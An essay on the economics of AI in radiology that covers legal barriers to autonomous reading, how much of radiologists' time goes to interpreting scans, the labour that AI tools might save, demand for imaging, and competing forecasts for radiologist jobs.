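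The rules may also partly explain why there is so little evidence. A company that can't legally sell a mammogram reader that works alone has little reason to pay for a large American trial of one, and without such a trial lawmakers have little reason to change the law. Researchers could avoid this problem by having AI record a result for each mammogram and hiding it from the radiologist, who would read as usual. Two years of follow-up would then show which cancers the AI and the radiologist had each missed, and no woman's care would depend on the software during the study.

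Katz urged the other chief executives to press for changes to New York's regulations, according to Radiology Business. Such changes might eventually help make it legal for AI to read chest X-rays alone, but not mammograms, because a federal statute requires a physician for those and only Congress can amend it.

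## Tasks, costs and the demand for scans

Even if Congress changed the law and software could read every scan as well as a radiologist, hospitals might still employ as many radiologists as before. That would depend on how much of their time radiologists spend reading scans, how much of that time AI saves, and how fast the number of scans grows.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new technology may take over some tasks, speed up others and create new ones, so its effect on the job depends on the balance of these changes. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply this model to radiology. They judge that image recognition directly affects only two of the 29 tasks listed for radiologists in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. Both involve interpreting images. The other 27 include taking histories, counselling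 patients and treating complications.

Counting tasks makes the job look safer from automation than it is. The list gives organising staff schedules the same weight as reading scans, even though reading scans can fill most of a shift. It also includes treating tumours with radiation, which another specialty mostly does.

A more useful part of the paper is its distinction between prediction and judgement. Prediction here means using existing data to fill in missing information, as a radiologist does when inferring a disease from an image. Judgement means weighing how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A doctor needs both to decide on a biopsy. If *p* is the probability of cancer, *M* the harm of missing one and *B* the harm of a needless biopsy, the biopsy is worth doing when:

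p × M > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + M)

If missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the probability of cancer, *p*, is above 2%. Software may estimate *p* better than a radiologist, but somebody still has to decide how bad a needless biopsy would be for a frail 88-year-old who dreads hospitals. As the price of predictions falls, doctors can make more decisions of this kind, so the three economists expected judgement to become more valuable.

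Some judgements can be made once and then automated. After a screening programme has chosen its threshold, software can apply it to every mammogram. Agrawal and his co-authors point out that to automate a decision, somebody must specify in advance what to do for each prediction, which is easiest when the choice is yes or no. Recall from breast screening is such a choice, but an abdominal CT for weight loss could lead to dozens of next steps. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) also found that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement less valuable, and that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. A hospital might do this if a radiologist's second look caught a few more cancers but cost more than the hospital was willing to pay.

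As in *Prediction Machines*, the economists leave open who will do the remaining work. A family doctor may be better able than a radiologist to choose a treatment, and an experienced technologist may be the best person to supervise other technologists. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the workers most at risk are those whose core skill is prediction, such as London taxi drivers, who spent two to four years memorising the city's streets. Navigation apps let other drivers find a route as well as they could. A radiologist who reads scans all day is more like those taxi drivers than a radiologist who also does biopsies is.

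### The origin of the 36% estimate

Mousa and Gans both argue that AI threatens radiologists less than people expected because reading scans takes up only about a third of their time. The figure comes from Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*. A trained observer followed 14 radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals in the Vancouver area and found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. The next largest shares went to preparing and monitoring studies (12.7%) and image-guided procedures (10.9%), according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. Other hospital staff consulted or interrupted the radiologists about six times an hour.

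The study was small and is now old. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports that it covered about 154 hours in October and November 2012, or 11 hours per radiologist. All the shifts began at 8 a.m. and ended by 5 p.m., hours when colleagues ask questions and there are meetings to attend. The researchers left out interventional radiologists, who would have lowered the share of time spent reading. Since 2012 the number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists in both the United States and Britain, so reading probably takes up more of the day now.

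As a reader of Mousa's article pointed out, the estimate fits especially badly for remote radiologists, who have almost no contact with patients and little with other doctors. Jeff Chang of Rad AI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. In a ten-hour shift, that would be one every three or four minutes, which leaves little time for other work.

In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz arrived at a much higher figure, 66.7%, by averaging the Vancouver results with those of a study that followed a single neuroradiology trainee. His figure is an estimate of the time radiologists spend performing and interpreting studies, a broader category because it includes procedures. He also tested a figure of 80% because both studies leaned towards academic hospitals. *Getting the measure of radiological workload* describes a survey of hospitals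 in which about 32% of radiologists' staffing in 2009 went on work not captured in counts of reports, leaving about two thirds for work that was. The 36% figure may be accurate for daytime work in those Vancouver hospitals, but it is probably too low for the profession as a whole.

### How much time AI would free

If reading takes 36% of working time and AI cuts reading time by 30%, it frees 0.36 × 0.30 = 10.8% of total time. The same work then takes 89.2% of the original hours, so 12% more work would fill the day again (1 / 0.892 = 1.12). If AI cuts reading time by 90%, it frees 32.4% of total time, and 48% more work would fill the day. These figures are considerably larger with the higher estimates of reading time.

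| Share of time spent reading | Cut in reading time | Total time freed | Extra work needed to absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 30% | 11% | 12% |
| 36% | 90% | 32% | 48% |
| 67% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 67% | 90% | 60% | 152% |
| 80% | 30% | 24% | 32% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 257% |

US caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. At that rate, they would take three to four years to grow by 12%, about 12 years to grow by 48% and nearly 30 years to grow by 152%. A 30% cut in reading time spread over several years would therefore be unlikely to eliminate jobs. A 90% cut within five years would reduce the need for radiologists by about 21% if reading takes up 36% of their time, and by more than half if it takes up 67%.

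These calculations assume that all other work grows in line with the number of scans. Choosing protocols and phoning in urgent results do, but teaching and committee meetings do not. If no other work grew with scans, keeping radiologists busy at the 36% share would require 43% more scans after a 30% cut, and ten times as many after a 90% cut. The true figures lie between these and the earlier ones.

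A hospital may not be able to cut staff when scans take less time to read. A small hospital that needs one radiologist on site during the day will still need one if reading takes 30% less time. A large company that reads scans remotely for many hospitals can combine the time saved and hire fewer people.

The economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that doctors will spend more time on tasks that AI can't do. He compares them with accountants, who moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over routine calculations. This is plausible for procedures and consultations that patients are already waiting for. But somebody has to pay for the extra work, and a hospital short of money might prefer to save on salaries. Herpfer also says the job will not disappear until AI can do all of its tasks, which may be true even if the number of jobs falls by half.

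### Cheaper reading and other reasons for more scans

The Economist and Hinton argued that cheaper reading would lead doctors to order more scans. Suppose that reading makes up a third of the cost of a scan, and the machine, staff and supplies make up the rest. Cutting the cost of reading by 90% would then make the whole scan only 30% cheaper. To absorb the time freed in the 36% example, doctors would have to order 48% more scans. Demand would therefore have to be elastic, meaning that the quantity rises by a larger percentage than the price falls. The extra scans would also require enough scanners and technologists, and some places already have a shortage of technologists.

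Waiting time can affect demand for scans more than price does, especially when an insurer pays. The switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is the best historical example. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Elsewhere, the median wait for a report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the use of imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and patients had more imaging per doctor's visit. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

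Digital systems probably account for only part of this growth, because scanners were also getting faster. US growth then slowed for part of the period up to 2016, although hospitals kept their digital systems. This is consistent with the theory, because a single drop in waiting time might cause only one jump in demand. Kaiser Permanente's *Medical imaging rates keep rising despite push to reduce them* (2019) describes a study of more than 135 million examinations in the United States and Ontario, which found that growth later sped up again.

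Faster reading is a poor explanation for the most recent growth in demand, because reports have been arriving later. Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, reports that the time between a scan and its interpretation has increased dramatically over the past decade, mostly in the last several years.

Demand has also grown for reasons that have nothing to do with the cost of reading:

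- **Ageing.** According to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), older people use imaging at two or more times the rate of everyone else. Ageing works slowly, however. If people over 65 went from 15% to 18% of the population and had twice as many scans as younger people, the number of scans per person would rise by only 2.6%.
- **Insurance.** More Americans gained coverage under the Affordable Care Act.
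- **Defensive ordering.** Emergency and family doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Interviews support this explanation but do not show how many scans it accounts for. It is also hard to separate from convenience, since a busy emergency doctor may find it quicker to order a scan than to examine the patient fully.

These causes would have increased radiologists' work without AI, so the rise in caseloads is not evidence that AI increases demand for scans. Better software alone will not speed them up either. If the time saved by AI grew very quickly, radiologists' jobs would depend on how many more scans doctors ordered when reading became cheaper or faster, and little is known about that.

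Researchers disagree about whether demand for scans has been rising. In a 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues argued that declining use of imaging had allowed the United States to manage without more radiologists. The American College of Radiology's research institute replied that the article relied heavily on data from 2003 to 2016, and that Medicare patients have had substantially more CT and MRI scans since then. The institute represents a profession with an interest in showing that it is overworked, but a co-author of the study with the older data agrees that it does not show what demand is today.

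The work in each scan can grow too. *The effects of changes in utilization and technological advancements of cross-sectional imaging* covers one institution from 1999 to 2010. The number of CT and MRI studies rose by 75%, and the number of images per study rose from about 110 to 640, so the total number of images rose tenfold. By 2010 each radiologist had to interpret an image every three or four seconds.

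### Why narrow tools save little labour

Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on a chest CT, two of them looking for lung nodules. A perfect nodule detector would save at most two minutes, because the radiologist would still have to examine the heart, blood vessels, bones and upper abdomen. It would save no time on a knee MRI. Mousa reports that about 60% of radiology AI models are for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, but that these conditions account for a minority of US imaging.

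Real detectors also make mistakes, so radiologists have to check their marks. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down for this reason. An older study, *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, timed radiologists as they read mammograms with computer-aided detection and found that each additional mark was associated with a 4.35% increase in reading time. Lehman and colleagues calculated that there were two to four false marks per woman, which would add between 9% and 19% to reading time. The timing study adjusted for breast density and for how suspicious the mammogram was, but mammograms with many marks may still have been harder to read in other ways.

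Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Wachter that today's AI assistants resemble a back-seat driver who keeps pointing out hazards. He would rather the software took over the driving. Some companies do not promise to save labour. The founder of Qure.ai told Issue Number One that the company's selling point is earlier diagnosis rather than a lower workload.

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* estimates how much time AI tools could save radiologists. For CT, Langlotz assumes that detection tools save no time on average, while triage and diagnostic tools save 1% each. Hospitals that bought all three kinds would therefore save about 2% of the time radiologists spend reading CT scans. Many of his figures are his own estimates because nobody has measured the effects reliably.

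According to Wachter, each tool also costs tens of thousands of dollars a year in subscription and operating costs, and getting a single use approved may cost more than $1 million. A radiologist who earns $571,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs about $285 an hour, ignoring benefits. A tool that costs $50,000 a year would therefore have to save 175 hours a year to pay for itself. If it saved 30 seconds per scan, that would take 21,000 relevant scans. Ten such tools would cost nearly as much as a radiologist, not counting the staff needed to connect and monitor them.

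AuntMinnie's *Can radiology AI save itself?* explains that the financial case for AI rests largely on saving radiologists' time, so AI appeals most to facilities that employ their own radiologists. If a hospital buys the software but a separate practice employs the radiologists, the practice benefits from the time saved, not the hospital.

### Models that cover many findings

With a model that checks for many conditions, as DAMO RADAR does, a hospital can buy and connect one product instead of dozens, and radiologists don't have to choose the right tool for each question.

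A model that covers more conditions does not reduce labour proportionally. As long as the model might miss something important, a radiologist has to look at the whole scan, whether the model covers 14 conditions or 146. Radiologists who used DAMO RADAR's prompts still took about 31% less time per case in the laboratory. If that held up in practice for all scans, it would match the 30% example above. A much larger time saving would require hospitals to trust the software enough to let radiologists skip some scans.

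In his model, Langlotz assumes that within five years AI could clear 40% of X-rays and 50% of mammograms without a radiologist, and that using AI to draft reports would save 20% of the reading time on the rest. Together, these two tools would cut reading time by 52% for X-rays and 60% for mammograms. For CT, he assumes that AI could clear only 3% of scans, a figure he calls speculative, so reading time would fall by about 22%. If AI could clear half of CT scans, it would fall by 60%. His forecast that radiologists will keep their jobs therefore depends partly on radiologists still having to read nearly every CT scan.

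AI also creates work. Langlotz assumes that reporting findings unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as calcium in the heart's arteries on a chest CT, would add 2% to the time spent interpreting CT scans and X-rays. He leaves out the work of monitoring the software, although the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report* lists evaluating and overseeing AI among radiologists' duties.

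### The case that job losses are only delayed

Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that AI currently gives him more decisions to make each day. He compares it to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as ordinary ones. He thinks medical AI is at about the stage those cars were at in 2010. If he is right, the extra checking is temporary, and the small savings from today's tools don't reliably predict what later ones will do. Wachter's forecast of a slow decline in the profession fits this view.

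*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, an online essay, puts more weight on the law. Its author checked ten randomly chosen radiology AI products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. This shows that patients cannot legally replace a radiologist with software, but not that the software would be good enough. The essay also argues that the limited supply of radiologists would keep their number steady even if demand fell, so lower demand would reduce their pay instead. Average pay has risen. It might have risen further without AI, but there is no sign so far that demand has weakened.

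These views lead to different predictions. If Herpfer is right, radiologists will spend less of their day reading scans and more on procedures and consultation, but their number and pay will not fall. If the delay is temporary, employment will change little until software can report whole examinations without human review, and will then fall despite the growth in scans. If legal protection matters most, jobs will last as long as the law requires a doctor, however good the software becomes, and will disappear first in countries that drop the requirement.

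All three are compatible with a continued rise in the number of scans, so such a rise would not help to decide between them. The pay of remote radiologists would be more informative. They do little besides read scans, and their employers can pool small savings across many hospitals. If AI starts to reduce the demand for readers, the price of a remote reading should therefore fall before hospitals cut their own staff.
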